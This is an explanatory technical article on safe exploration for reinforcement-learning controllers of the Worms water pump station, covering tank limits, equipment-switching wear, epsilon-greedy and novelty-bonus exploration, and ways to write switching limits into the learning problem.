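# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Infrastructure Control with Limits on Equipment Switching

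## How a learning controller runs a pump station, and the limits it must keep

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller acts, observes how the system responds, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts its later choices to increase its total score. Researchers have tried the method on building ventilation, wastewater pumps and power distribution grids, where demand shifts through the day and a good schedule is hard to write by hand.

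To improve, such a controller must sometimes take an action other than the one it currently rates best, because it has no other way to find out whether its rating is right. This is called exploration. In a waterworks, a bad trial can wear a motor or leave a tank low on a hot afternoon. Safe exploration is the study of how a controller can keep learning while its trials stay within limits that the plant's owner has set.

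### The station at Worms

The water system in Worms, Germany, serves about 120,000 people, according to *Safety through Intrinsically Motivated Imitation Learning* (Donâncio and Vercouter, 2022). Pumps use the most energy in water supply (Roclawski, Sterle and colleagues, 2022, *IOT.H2O*), so the choice of which pump to run, and when, affects the electricity bill. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, released three years of minute-by-minute records from the Worms pump station, made while people ran it, and a simulator for testing learning controllers.

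The utility draws water from wells, treats it and holds it in a reservoir. Four distribution pumps push it through the network and up into two storage tanks about 47 m above the pump station. The pumps run at fixed speed, so each is either on or off. NP1 moves the most water and uses the most power, and NP4 the least. Operators normally run one pump at a time or none, and run two only when demand is exceptionally high. The controller therefore has five actions, one for each pump and one for "all off", and picks one every minute, or 1,440 times a day.

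Donâncio and Vercouter give the share of time the operators spent on each action in the year of records used for evaluation. The last column converts those shares into average time per day.

| Action | Share of time | Per average day |
|---|---|---|
| All pumps off | 30.47% | 7 h 19 min |
| NP1 (largest) | 8.30% | 2 h 00 min |
| NP2 | 43.42% | 10 h 25 min |
| NP3 | 8.31% | 2 h 00 min |
| NP4 (smallest) | 9.50% | 2 h 17 min |

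Donâncio and colleagues treat the two tanks as one, with a volume of 16,000 cubic metres and a greatest depth of 10 m. Each metre of level therefore holds 1,600 cubic metres. The level follows from a simple balance, which MathWorks' *Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* writes for a much smaller example tank:

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = Q_{\text{supply}}(t) - Q_{\text{demand}}(t)$$

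Here *A* is the floor area of the tank, *h* is the water level, and the two *Q* terms are the flows in and out. Suppose supply exceeds demand by 800 cubic metres an hour. In the Worms tank, which has an area of 1,600 square metres, the water level would rise by half a metre an hour, or about 8 mm a minute. The MathWorks tank has an area of 40 square metres and a height of 7 m, so the same imbalance would fill it from empty in 21 minutes. Large storage gives a learning controller time to correct a mistake, so a result from Worms does not carry over to a station with a small tank.

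The sources describe the tanks inconsistently. Donâncio and Vercouter say the two tanks have different capacities, and they model only one because the level in the other stays steady. If only half the volume takes part, each metre of level holds 800 cubic metres instead of 1,600, and the level changes twice as fast for the same flow. Anyone who reuses the 1,600 figure for a real safety margin should first check with the utility how much of the volume takes part.

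The flow from a fixed-speed pump varies with the tank level and town demand. The simulator finds this flow where two curves cross. One curve gives the pressure the pump can produce at each flow. The other gives the pressure needed to lift the water and overcome friction losses, which grow with the square of the flow. As the tank fills, the height the water must climb increases from 47 m to 57 m, and the pump delivers less. Town demand changes the slope of the second curve because pressure in the network falls when many people draw water. The controller therefore has to learn how the effect of "run NP2" varies with the hour and the tank level.

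Pumping water to a greater height also takes more energy. Hydraulic power is flow times density times gravity times head, so lifting 1,000 cubic metres an hour takes 136 kW through 50 m and 155 kW through 57 m, before losses in the pump. A reward based only on electricity use therefore favours keeping the water level in the tank low.

The operating rules work against that. The tank must not overflow, and at least 3 m of water (4,800 cubic metres) must stay in it so that operators can deal with unexpected events. Staying above this level also guarantees the minimum pressure in the network. The station has no water-quality sensors, so to keep the water fresh, the level must drop below a set mark once a day so that new water replaces old. Donâncio and colleagues put the mark at 6 m, while Donâncio and Vercouter put it at half of capacity, which is 5 m. The operators also want to avoid frequent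 switching and to spread the work over the pumps.

Their own routine meets all these limits with little difficulty. They fill the tank before the daily peak in consumption, then let the water level fall through the day, and they generally use each pump at most once a day.

### How the controller learns which pump to run

At each step the controller receives a *state*, the facts it uses to choose what to do. For Worms the state holds the tank level, current water consumption, time of day, month, the previous action, how long the pumps have run so far that day, and whether the level has already dropped below the renewal mark. The controller then picks an *action*. One minute later it receives a *reward*, a number that at Worms combines energy use with penalties for a bad tank level and for restarting a pump that has already run that day. The controller's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick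 an action in each state.

Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. The real station fits this model imperfectly because sensors are noisy and the next hour's demand is unknown, so the Worms researchers use the partially observable version, in which the controller observes only part of the state.

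A good policy looks past the next minute. The usual objective is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor γ matters more on a slow plant than it seems to, because γ and the length of the time step together determine how far ahead the controller looks. Donâncio and Vercouter use 0.99, a common default. At one-minute steps, a reward loses half its weight in 69 minutes, and a penalty eight hours away counts for less than 1% of its full value. The controller therefore gives little weight to almost all of a tank's decline from morning to evening. The power-grid test problem in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (Gao and Yu, 2022) uses a lower factor, 0.95, but half-hour steps, so a reward takes nearly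 seven hours to lose half its weight. To look equally far ahead at one-minute steps, the Worms controller would need a factor of about 0.998.

Many learning methods, including the ones the Worms researchers use, estimate a *Q-value* for every pair of state and action. The Q-value is the expected total discounted future reward if the controller takes that action now and acts well afterwards. With accurate Q-values, the controller only has to look up the five Q-values for the present state and take the action with the highest.

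The controller starts with poor estimates and corrects them from experience. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, it applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where α sets the size of the correction. Take an estimate of 10 for "run NP2". The minute brings a reward of 0.5, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 11. The fresh evidence is 0.5 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.39, which is 1.39 above the old figure. With α at 0.1 the estimate moves to 10.139. Repeated many times over many states, such corrections pass news of a penalty backwards to the decisions that led to it.

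A table of Q-values would be far too large. Tank level to the nearest centimetre, minute of the day, month and previous action give 86 million combinations, without counting water consumption or running times. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the Q-value of each action. It can also do this for states it has never visited, but those estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

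The update corrects only the estimate for the action the controller actually took. If early bad luck gives NP3 a low estimate, and the controller always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never tries NP3 again. The common remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the controller takes a uniformly random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually begin with a large ε and shrink it. Gao and Yu start ε at 1.0 for their deep Q-network, which makes every action random, and let it fall to 0.02. The method is simple, but Donâncio and colleagues warn that it conflicts with holding one pump setting for many minutes.

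### Why starting and stopping wears equipment

An induction motor, the usual drive for a fixed-speed pump, draws several times its running current until it comes up to speed. Heating in the windings grows with the square of the current, so at six times the running current they heat thirty-six times as fast. A fan on the motor shaft provides little cooling during a start because it is still turning slowly. The metal expands as it heats and contracts as it cools, and each cycle slightly loosens the insulation and rotor bars. The sudden torque also stresses the shaft, coupling and bearings. One start does little harm if the motor has time to cool before the next, but starts in quick succession add heat to windings that are still hot.

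Starting or stopping a pump also stresses the pipe, because a long column of water sends a pressure wave along it when the flow starts or stops. A sudden stop can also slam the valve that prevents backflow. The count of switches should therefore include stops as well as starts.

Refrigeration compressors have the same motor heating and also a lubrication problem. While the compressor is off, refrigerant can dissolve in the oil. At the next start, the pressure drops, the mixture foams, and the bearings run on thin oil for a while. The more often a compressor cycles, the more time its bearings run on thin oil.

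Switching wears power grid equipment differently, by eroding electrical contacts. A tap changer is a mechanical selector on a transformer that raises or lowers the voltage by connecting to a different point on the winding. It moves while current flows, and each move creates an arc that burns a little metal off the contacts. The tap changers in Gao and Yu's grid have 33 positions, and each step between them changes the voltage by 0.625 per cent. A single command can therefore move the mechanism through 32 steps, so Gao and Yu penalize the controller for every position moved, regardless of how many commands it gave. Switching also damages the contacts that connect capacitor banks, which utilities use to support the voltage. An uncharged bank behaves like a short circuit for an instant when it is connected, and the inrush of current pits the contacts and can weld them together.

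It is much harder to say how much a single start shortens the equipment's life. Donâncio and colleagues acknowledge that an operating strategy's effect on the equipment is difficult to measure, so they try to keep the number of switches low instead. Most switching limits are also based on the number of switches rather than the wear they cause, although starting a hot motor does a different amount of damage from starting a cold one.

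### The usual forms of switching limit

The most direct limit on switching is a minimum on-time. Chen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Cold*, studied compressor control with data from an industrial refrigeration facility in the United States. In their case study, the second compressor must stay on for at least 60 minutes after each start, to prevent damage from repeated switching. A countdown begins when the compressor starts, and the controller may not turn the compressor off until the countdown ends. The countdown is part of the state, so the policy can account for the time remaining. Similarly, a minimum off-time keeps a machine off for a set period after each stop, which gives its motor time to cool. The general term for the shortest time a device must stay on or off is *dwell time*.

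A maximum number of starts per hour addresses motor heating more directly than a minimum on-time does. The right maximum depends on the motor, the inertia of its load and the starting method. This limit allows a short run when one is needed, as long as the pump has starts left in that hour. A minimum on-time also limits how often the pump can start. If the pump must stay on for 60 minutes and then off for at least one, its starts are at least 61 minutes apart.

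A daily budget suits equipment whose wear builds up over years. The practice at Worms of using each pump once a day amounts to such a budget, although nobody there has written it down as a hard rule. Each pump starts once and stops once, so the whole station makes at most eight switches a day. Replacing one running pump with another is one change of action but two switches, because one pump stops and another starts, so counting only action changes would understate the switching by half.

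Utilities also limit switching indirectly, through a dead band. In one of Gao and Yu's test grids, the ordinary control logic connects a capacitor when the voltage falls below 118 V, disconnects it above 122 V, and does nothing in between, so the voltage has to move 4 V before the device reverses. This reduces switching on an ordinary day but doesn't cap the number of switches, since a voltage that swings widely will switch the capacitor at every swing.

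### Limits on actions and limits on the plant

All of these rules except the dead band concern the controller's own past actions, of which it has an exact record. It can therefore check them without a forecast, by reading a timer before it stops a pump and a counter before it starts one. For these checks to work, the record must also include starts and stops that came from elsewhere, such as a manual override or a protective trip.

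A *state limit* is a bound on the condition of the plant, such as the 3 m floor at Worms, the highest permitted temperature in a cold store, or the band of 5% either side of nominal voltage on a distribution grid. Donâncio and Vercouter (2020), in *IoT for Supervision and Control of Water Distribution Systems*, list several for water systems, including a minimum reserve in the tanks and a minimum pressure in the pipes. To keep within a state limit, the controller must predict how the plant's condition will change. When the tank at Worms is at 3.2 m, it holds 320 cubic metres above the floor, and whether starting the smallest pump will be enough depends on how much water 120,000 people use in the next hour.

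The simplest policy from Chen and colleagues starts the second compressor whenever the stored cooling could not cover the largest possible heat load over the next minute. The policy doesn't require a forecast of the likely load, but its guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the largest possible load.

The daily renewal rule at Worms requires only that the level fall below the mark at some time during the day. The plant can't break this limit in any single minute, so the state includes a flag that records whether the level has fallen below the mark that day.

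Keeping one kind of limit can also break the other. Suppose a pump must run for an hour after each start and delivers 800 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. Each start will raise the water level in the tank by half a metre, whatever the controller decides later. If the pump starts when the level is 9.6 m, the controller must either let the tank overflow or stop the pump before the hour is up. Chen and colleagues encounter a milder form of this problem in the cold store, where the compulsory hour at full capacity typically removes more heat than the rooms need and part of the surplus cooling leaks away.

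The standard way to put both kinds of limit into a learning problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It keeps the reward for what the owner wants more of, and adds one or more separate costs, each with a budget that its expected total must not exceed:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

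For one day at Worms, the first cost could count switches, with a budget of 8. The second could add 1 for every minute the tank spends below 3 m, with a budget of 0. Many papers discount the costs as well as the reward. That would be a mistake for a daily count, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a switch at 8 a.m. would count less than a hundredth as much as one at the midnight before.

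Someone still has to specify the costs. In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros consider the case where nobody has, and the learner receives rewards and examples of safe behaviour but neither the constraints nor the costs. Worms falls between these two cases. Specialists chose a number for the floor, but the acceptable amount of switching must be inferred from what the operators do.

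The formula limits the expected cost, which is an average, so anyone who approves such a system needs to interpret the budget carefully. A policy that makes 4 switches on half of all days and 12 on the others meets a budget of 8 exactly, so the CMDP as written does not enforce 8 as a daily ceiling. A budget of 0 is stricter, because a cost that can never be negative averages zero only if it practically never occurs. But even this budget applies only to the policy that solves the problem. A learner that drains the tank below 3 m a hundred times before finding a policy that never does so has still found a valid solution.

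## What random exploration does to the pumps and the tank

Donâncio and colleagues list exploration among the open problems of the Worms station and raise two objections to the usual methods. Epsilon-greedy exploration works against long, steady pump runs and may settle too early on a poor policy. Methods that seek out unfamiliar states can take the plant into states that make no sense for a waterworks or break its safety limits. The paper gives no figures for these objections, but a short calculation provides them for the first.

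### How often epsilon-greedy switches the pumps

Suppose that the controller rates NP2 as the best action for the whole day. With ε at 0.1, it draws a random action in one minute out of ten. One draw in five lands on NP2 anyway, so the probability that the controller departs from NP2 in any given minute is

$$d = \varepsilon \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.08$$

There are two ways for the action to change from one minute to the next. Either exactly one of the two minutes is a departure, which has probability 2*d*(1−*d*), or both are departures to different actions. Two departures match one time in four, so the second case has probability 0.75*d*². Together:

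$$P(\text{action change}) = 2d(1-d) + 0.75\,d^2 = 0.1472 + 0.0048 = 0.152$$

Over 1,440 minutes this comes to about 219 action changes a day.

The number of switches is higher because replacing one pump with another counts as two switches. A pump that is on in any given minute with probability *p* switches with probability 2*p*(1−*p*) per minute. NP2 is on 92% of the time and each of the other three pumps 2% of the time, which gives 0.265 switches a minute for the station, or 381 a day. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, including 1.0 and 0.02, the ends of the range that Gao and Yu's power-grid controller uses during training.

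| ε | Chance of departing from NP2 | Action changes per day | Switches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1,152 | 1,843 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 219 | 381 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 46 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 23 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 2.3 | 4 |

The operators' routine needs at most eight switches a day. At ε = 0.1, exploration alone produces almost 48 times that number. NP2 alone starts 106 times a day, or more than four times an hour, and runs for an average of 12.5 minutes before the next interruption. Almost every trial of another pump lasts a single minute, so nearly all of these trials would violate the 60-minute minimum on-time that Chen and colleagues used for their cold-store compressor. Even at ε = 0.001, exploration produces half as many switches a day as the operators' maximum.

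Shrinking ε over time reduces switching too late to prevent the damage. If ε fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.02 over 100 days, the station would switch about 131,000 times in that period. The operators would need 45 years to reach the same number at eight switches a day.

These figures rest on the assumption that the controller returns to NP2 after every trial. The state at Worms includes the previous action, so a controller could learn to keep running whichever pump is already on. Only the random draws would then change the action, and at ε = 0.1 there would be 115 changes a day instead of 219. Early in training, however, the figures are too low because the Q-values are still changing, and the action with the highest estimate can change from minute to minute, adding to the random changes.

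The length of the time step affects wear as much as ε does. With half-hour steps, the same five actions and the same ε of 0.1 would produce only about seven action changes a day. Estimating wear from an ε reported in a paper therefore requires multiplying it by the number of decisions per day.

### How little a one-minute trial reveals

All this switching teaches the controller little, because each trial barely changes the tank level. Assume a pump delivers 1,000 cubic metres an hour. In one minute it moves 17 cubic metres, which raises the level of the Worms tank by about 1 cm. If the pump it replaced would have delivered 800 cubic metres an hour, the trial changes the level by only 2 mm. The controller then returns to its usual action, and the level follows almost the same course as it would have without the trial.

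To find out what a different schedule would achieve, the controller would have to stay with it. At ε = 0.1, the probability of drawing one given pump other than NP2 in any minute is 0.02. The probability of drawing it for 60 minutes in a row is

$$0.02^{60} \approx 10^{-102}$$

Even much shorter runs are rare. A three-minute run of a given pump happens about once every three months, and a five-minute run about once every 600 years. Raising ε to 1.0, so that every action is random, increases the chance of a full-hour run to only about 10⁻⁴².

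Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, regard this lack of persistence as the method's main limitation. Their example is an open grid in which the current policy walks straight down from the middle of the top edge. With ε at 0.5 or below, the learner hardly ever leaves a narrow band around that path. Even with purely random actions, it takes a very large number of steps to reach the bottom corners, because the chance of moving consistently in one direction falls exponentially with the number of steps. They propose repeating a randomly chosen action for a while, which is one of several methods of holding actions for longer.

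The same arithmetic applies to video games. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) explains that when a reward comes only after a particular sequence of *N* actions, the time a random player needs to reach it grows exponentially with *N*. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of chambers to collect keys and other items, and uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At one step a minute, that many steps take 347 days.

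Learning can get stuck at Worms when random exploration runs a pump for only a minute at a time. Suppose a controller tops up the tank in small amounts and keeps it near 4 m all day. The operators' own plan, which is to fill the tank before the daily peak, might be better. To discover it, the controller would have to run a large pump for several hours before the peak. Instead, it tries NP1 for one minute, which uses more electricity, adds a start and a stop, and raises the level by a centimetre, too little to help at the peak. Each trial therefore lowers the estimated value of running NP1. That estimate may be correct for one minute, but the trials don't show what running NP1 for three hours would do.

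Q-learning partly solves this problem. Its update uses the best estimate for the next state, so it can in principle assemble a long run from one-minute pieces collected on different days. But it needs pieces from every stage of the run, including minutes with the tank at 5, 6 and 7 m shortly before the peak. A controller that always returns to 4 m never records those minutes, so the neural network has to estimate their values without data, from the states that were recorded.

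Epsilon-greedy nevertheless performs well on many problems, and Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) try to explain which ones in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They define a quantity called the myopic exploration gap, which depends on the problem, the exploration method and the kind of value estimate the learner uses. The number of samples the learner needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the samples. Roughly, the gap is wide where small random departures from the current policy easily lead to a better one. Comparing the pumps' electricity use in the Worms problem is like that, because running NP3 for a minute is enough to measure its flow and power at the present tank level. Epsilon-greedy is poorly suited to the other part of the problem, deciding when to fill the tank.

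Controls that vary continuously, such as a motor's speed, also have this weakness. Designers usually add random noise to the chosen setting. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends noise that drifts smoothly instead of noise that is unrelated from one moment to the next.

### Why the search for unfamiliar states leads out of bounds

When ε is small, each trial is at least too short to endanger the tank. This protection is missing near the start of training, when every action is random and the pumps run four-fifths of the time, however much water the town is using. If the pumps deliver an average of 1,000 cubic metres an hour while running and the town draws 600, the Worms tank gains 200 cubic metres an hour, and its level rises by 3 m in a day. At that rate, the small tank in the MathWorks example would go from empty to overflowing in less than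 an hour and a half.

A more deliberate kind of exploration adds to the danger. One way to move a learner away from its habits is to give it an additional reward, called an exploration bonus, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as high when the agent visits novel states. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a common version in which the bonus is one divided by the square root of a count:

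$$b(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of times the learner has encountered state *s*. When there are too many states to count directly, a prediction model is used to infer an effective count from how much its probability for an observation changes after that observation occurs again. The bonus is 1 for a tank level encountered for the first time, 0.1 for one encountered 100 times, and 0.003 for one encountered 100,000 times.

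In a well-run waterworks, the rarely seen water levels include the ones the owner wants to avoid. Donâncio and Vercouter suggest that undesirable states occur less often in the operators' records, and they reward the controller for staying close to familiar states. A novelty bonus instead rewards it for reaching unfamiliar ones. At Worms, the range from 0 to 3 m, almost a third of the tank's depth, lies below the safety floor, and a controller that has kept to the rules has a visit count of zero for every level in it. The danger may increase during training. At first every state is new, including thousands of harmless ones, but once the controller has seen the safe levels many times, the largest remaining bonuses are for levels outside the limits.

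The Worms reward penalizes low levels, but the penalty is small near the floor. It starts from zero at 3 m and grows in proportion to the shortfall, reaching 10 points a minute at 2 m. At 2.95 m it is only 0.5 points a minute. If a designer added the bonus above at full weight, the bonus for the first visit to 2.95 m would exceed the penalty. A smaller weight reduces the incentive to let the level fall below 3 m, but it also reduces the exploration that the bonus was meant to produce.

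Bonuses also overcome the lack of persistence that keeps epsilon-greedy close to its usual path. Dabney and colleagues point out that bonuses become part of the values the controller maximises, so it can work towards them over many steps. A controller that predicts a bonus at 2.9 m can leave the pumps off for hours to reach that level, draining a tank of this size in a way that random one-minute trials almost never would. With the pumps off and the town drawing 600 cubic metres an hour, the level falls from 4 m to the 3 m floor in 2 hours and 40 minutes.

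*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports similar behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent earns a bonus based on its error in predicting a fixed random function of what it sees, and this error tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes. Once the agent had collected all the ordinary rewards it could reliably obtain, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping in between laser gates. The paper suggests that dangerous states might attract the agent because they are hard to reach and so seldom appear in its past experience. This explanation is tentative, and the game results don't provide a failure rate for pump stations. But the proposed mechanism could also operate in a plant if its dangerous states are rare and the agent gets a bonus for reaching rare states.

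A novelty bonus can also encourage switching. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example in which an agent can either carry out an inspection or keep a randomly changing display active. Over a long enough period, the count-based bonus favours the display, which keeps producing different observations even though the agent learns nothing about the world from them. The state at Worms includes the previous action and the pumps' running times. Each unusual sequence of starts and stops therefore creates a state the controller has not seen before, so it could collect bonuses just by switching. A designer using counts here should at least exclude the previous action and the running times from them.

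### Harm that appears hours after its cause

A tank usually falls below its minimum level because of earlier actions, not the one taken in that minute. Suppose that for three hours each morning the town draws 400 cubic metres an hour more than NP1 can deliver. The Worms tank then loses 75 cm during the peak, even with the largest pump running throughout. If it holds 3.6 m when the peak begins, it is within its limit, but the level will fall below the 3 m minimum after 2 hours and 24 minutes whatever the controller does. The operators could start a second pump, but the controller's five actions do not include that. The tank has therefore already left the set of *recoverable* states, those from which some permitted sequence of actions still keeps the system within every limit.

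The mistake was to leave the pumps off earlier in the night. If the controller did that four hours before the peak, the penalty arrives 384 steps later and, with a discount factor of 0.99, counts for about 2% of its full size. The ordinary Q-learning update also moves information back only one step at a time, so a single morning shortage barely changes the estimate for the decision that caused it. The Worms researchers store past transitions and replay the surprising ones more often, which lets the controller learn more from each shortage. It still needs a first shortage to learn from, because their reward contains no penalty at 3.01 m.

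*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes this difficulty in general terms. It defines an error state as one in which control ends with damage to the learner or to something else. A learner that explores at random without prior knowledge of the task must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. In the paper's example, a helicopter learning to hover with epsilon-greedy exploration may crash repeatedly. The paper's own method assumes that all error states lie outside the region covered by safe demonstrations, and a novelty bonus would reward the learner for leaving that region. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about infrastructure, noting that a network controller cannot deliberately overload a production network to learn.

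Wear is harder to learn about than a low tank. A motor that starts 106 times a day may run normally for months before its insulation fails. The Worms state does not include the temperature of the windings, so the controller would get no sign of the damage it was causing. By the time the motor failed, tens of thousands of decisions would be responsible. The controller cannot learn a limit on starts by trial and error within any useful period, so somebody has to supply it in advance.

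A later survey by the same two researchers, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), defines safe reinforcement learning as learning in problems where it matters to maintain reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", a method can satisfy this definition with a safe final policy alone, so anyone who has to approve a controller should ask whether a claim of safety covers learning, deployment, or both.

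### Whether a simulator removes the problem

The early part of training doesn't need the real station. Donâncio and colleagues supply a simulator, in which a motor can start 1,000 times a day without wearing out. There the learner can take random actions, empty the tank and discover the penalties without physical damage.

A simulator can also provide feedback that a live plant cannot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) trained a controller for pump speeds with epsilon-greedy exploration. The reward compared the controller's choice with the one a conventional search method found for the same situation, and was higher for results within 2% of the search's answer. The search has to try many settings under identical demand, which is possible in a simulator but not in a town's live network.

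A controller trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Donâncio and colleagues report that simulated electricity use at Worms differs from measured use because the simulator leaves out pump efficiency. It calculates only the hydraulic power, which is 136 kW for lifting 1,000 cubic metres an hour through 50 m. A pump that is 80% efficient draws 170 kW to do this, and one that is 65% efficient draws 210 kW, but the simulator gives 136 kW for both. One of the two Worms rewards depends on flow divided by power. Without efficiency, that ratio depends only on the height and friction the pump works against, so a controller trained this way could prefer the wrong pump. Designers can correct this particular error because they know about it.

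The simulator also omits the physical effects that the switching limits guard against. It calculates a steady flow for each minute, so it does not model starting current, hot windings or pressure waves. The controller will therefore avoid switching only as far as the reward discourages it. It also trains only on town demand recorded on past days. Hydraulic specialists validated the simulator, and it may be accurate enough for tank levels. But Donâncio and Vercouter also evaluated their trained policies in the simulator, so their results do not test how its errors would affect those policies in a real system.

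A simulator can produce samples faster, but it does not make them more useful or fix the lack of persistence. The chance of holding a given pump for an hour is still 10⁻¹⁰², so even at a million simulated minutes per second, the expected wait is around 10⁹⁶ seconds. García and Fernández (2012) complain that random exploration also wastes a great deal of time in regions irrelevant to the best policy. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) states that learning needs varied samples, but that variety alone is often not enough to find the best solution to harder exploration problems.

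Exploration is also needed at the real station if the controller has to adapt to it. The owner can avoid this by setting ε to zero when the controller goes into service, which leaves only the switches that the policy calls for. A controller that keeps learning without exploring will detect wear in NP2, because it runs NP2 every day, but if it never runs NP3, it won't detect that an overhaul has made NP3 the better pump. An ε of 0.001 would let it try NP3 about twice a week, for one minute each time, but exploration as a whole would add four switches a day.

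## Writing the limits into the learning problem

Trial and error reveals motor wear too late to be useful, so the designer has to write any limit on switching into the learning problem. The state needs to include the information the limit depends on, and the objective needs to penalize switching. For example, if the objective penalizes early stops, the state needs a timer so that the controller can distinguish them from later ones. The penalty is also necessary because a timer alone does not discourage early stops.

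### Adding timers and counts to the state

In a Markov decision process, history matters only through the present state. A minimum on-time breaks this rule unless the state includes a timer.

Suppose each pump at Worms had to run for at least 60 minutes after a start. At 9 a.m. on both Monday and Tuesday, the tank is at 9.8 m, NP2 is delivering 800 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, and NP2 has run for a total of 65 minutes since midnight. On Monday it ran without a break, so the controller may stop it at once. On Tuesday it ran for an hour before dawn, stopped, and started again five minutes ago, so it must run for another 55 minutes, although the tank will overflow in 24 minutes.

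The published Worms state is identical on the two mornings because it records each pump's total running time for the day and the previous action, but not the time since the last start. The controller therefore learns a single Q-value for "all off", which blends a permitted stop with a forbidden one. More training doesn't fix this, but adding a countdown from 60 to 0 for each pump to the state does, as in the cold-store study. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) likewise gives a heat-pump controller the compressor's previous on/off state and the time spent in that state whenever the reward penalizes starts.

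Other limits need other variables. A minimum off-time needs its own countdown, and a daily budget needs the number of switches left and the time of day. A cap of three starts in any 60 minutes needs the time since each of the last three starts, because a count alone doesn't show when the next start will be allowed. Four countdowns of 61 values each would make a table of Q-values almost 14 million times larger, but a neural network only needs four more inputs.

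Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, treat the remaining budget as a general-purpose addition to the state. Their variable *z* starts at the full budget *d* and changes at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Here *l* is the cost of the step and γ_l is the discount factor for costs. Because costs cannot be negative, *z* ends at zero or above only if the total cost stayed within the budget. For a daily count of switches, γ_l should be 1, so that the update simply subtracts each step's cost. Switching one pump off and another on then reduces a budget of 8 to 6. With γ_l at 0.99, any remaining budget would double every 69 minutes.

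Sootla and colleagues illustrate the need for this variable with a robot that has two safe paths through a hazardous area. The paths cross, and a robot that changes paths at the crossing spends too long in the hazard. At the crossing, the robot needs to know how much of its budget it has used, which its position alone doesn't show.

The same problem arises at Worms if all the pumps are off at 6 p.m. and the tank is at 4 m. With two switches left, the controller can start NP2 and stop it later. With one left, it can start NP2 but must then run it until midnight. With none left, it cannot keep the level from falling. A policy whose only input is the tank level would choose the same action in all three cases. If the number of switches left is also an input, the policy can learn to save two for the evening.

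Recording the count doesn't enforce the limit. A safety filter, which checks each action before it reaches the plant, can block a forbidden switch, but the policy still needs the count to plan the rest of the day.

### What the Worms reward charges for a switch

The simplest way to discourage switching is to subtract something from the reward. Both of the rewards that the Worms researchers designed contain the term

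$$\log\frac{1}{P+\omega} = -\ln(P+\omega)$$

where *P* is the number of minutes the chosen pump has already run that day. Donâncio and Vercouter set ω to 30 in the minute when the controller switches back to a pump that has already run that day, and to 1 otherwise. The charge for switching back is the difference between the two values, ln((*P*+30)/(*P*+1)).

| Minutes the pump has already run | Charge for switching back to it |
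|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 |
| 30 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 600 | 0.05 |

The charge for a start shrinks as the pump accumulates running time, although the wear does not. If anything, restarting a hot motor does more harm. At 600 minutes of running time, the charge equals the penalty for one minute with the tank 5 mm below its floor. In the earlier calculation, epsilon-greedy exploration with ε at 0.1 restarted NP2 about 105 times a day. If those restarts are evenly spaced, their charges total about 10 points, the same as the penalty for one minute with the tank at 2 m.

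A pump's first start of the day carries no penalty because ω stays at 1. Donâncio and colleagues also exempt the "all off" action in one of their two rewards, so a controller trained on that reward can stop a pump without being penalized.

The same term can even encourage switching, because it applies every minute a pump runs, not only when one switches. For a pump that has run for 600 minutes, the term is −6.40 per minute. Switching to a pump that has run for 100 minutes would change it to −4.87 in the minute of the switch and about −4.62 in the next. The electricity term varies by less than one point, so it cannot offset this difference. A controller that considered only this term, one minute ahead, would replace the running pump as soon as it had run 30 minutes longer than another, provided the tank still needed a pump running. In a day of continuous pumping, it would make about 36 replacements,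 or 72 switches.

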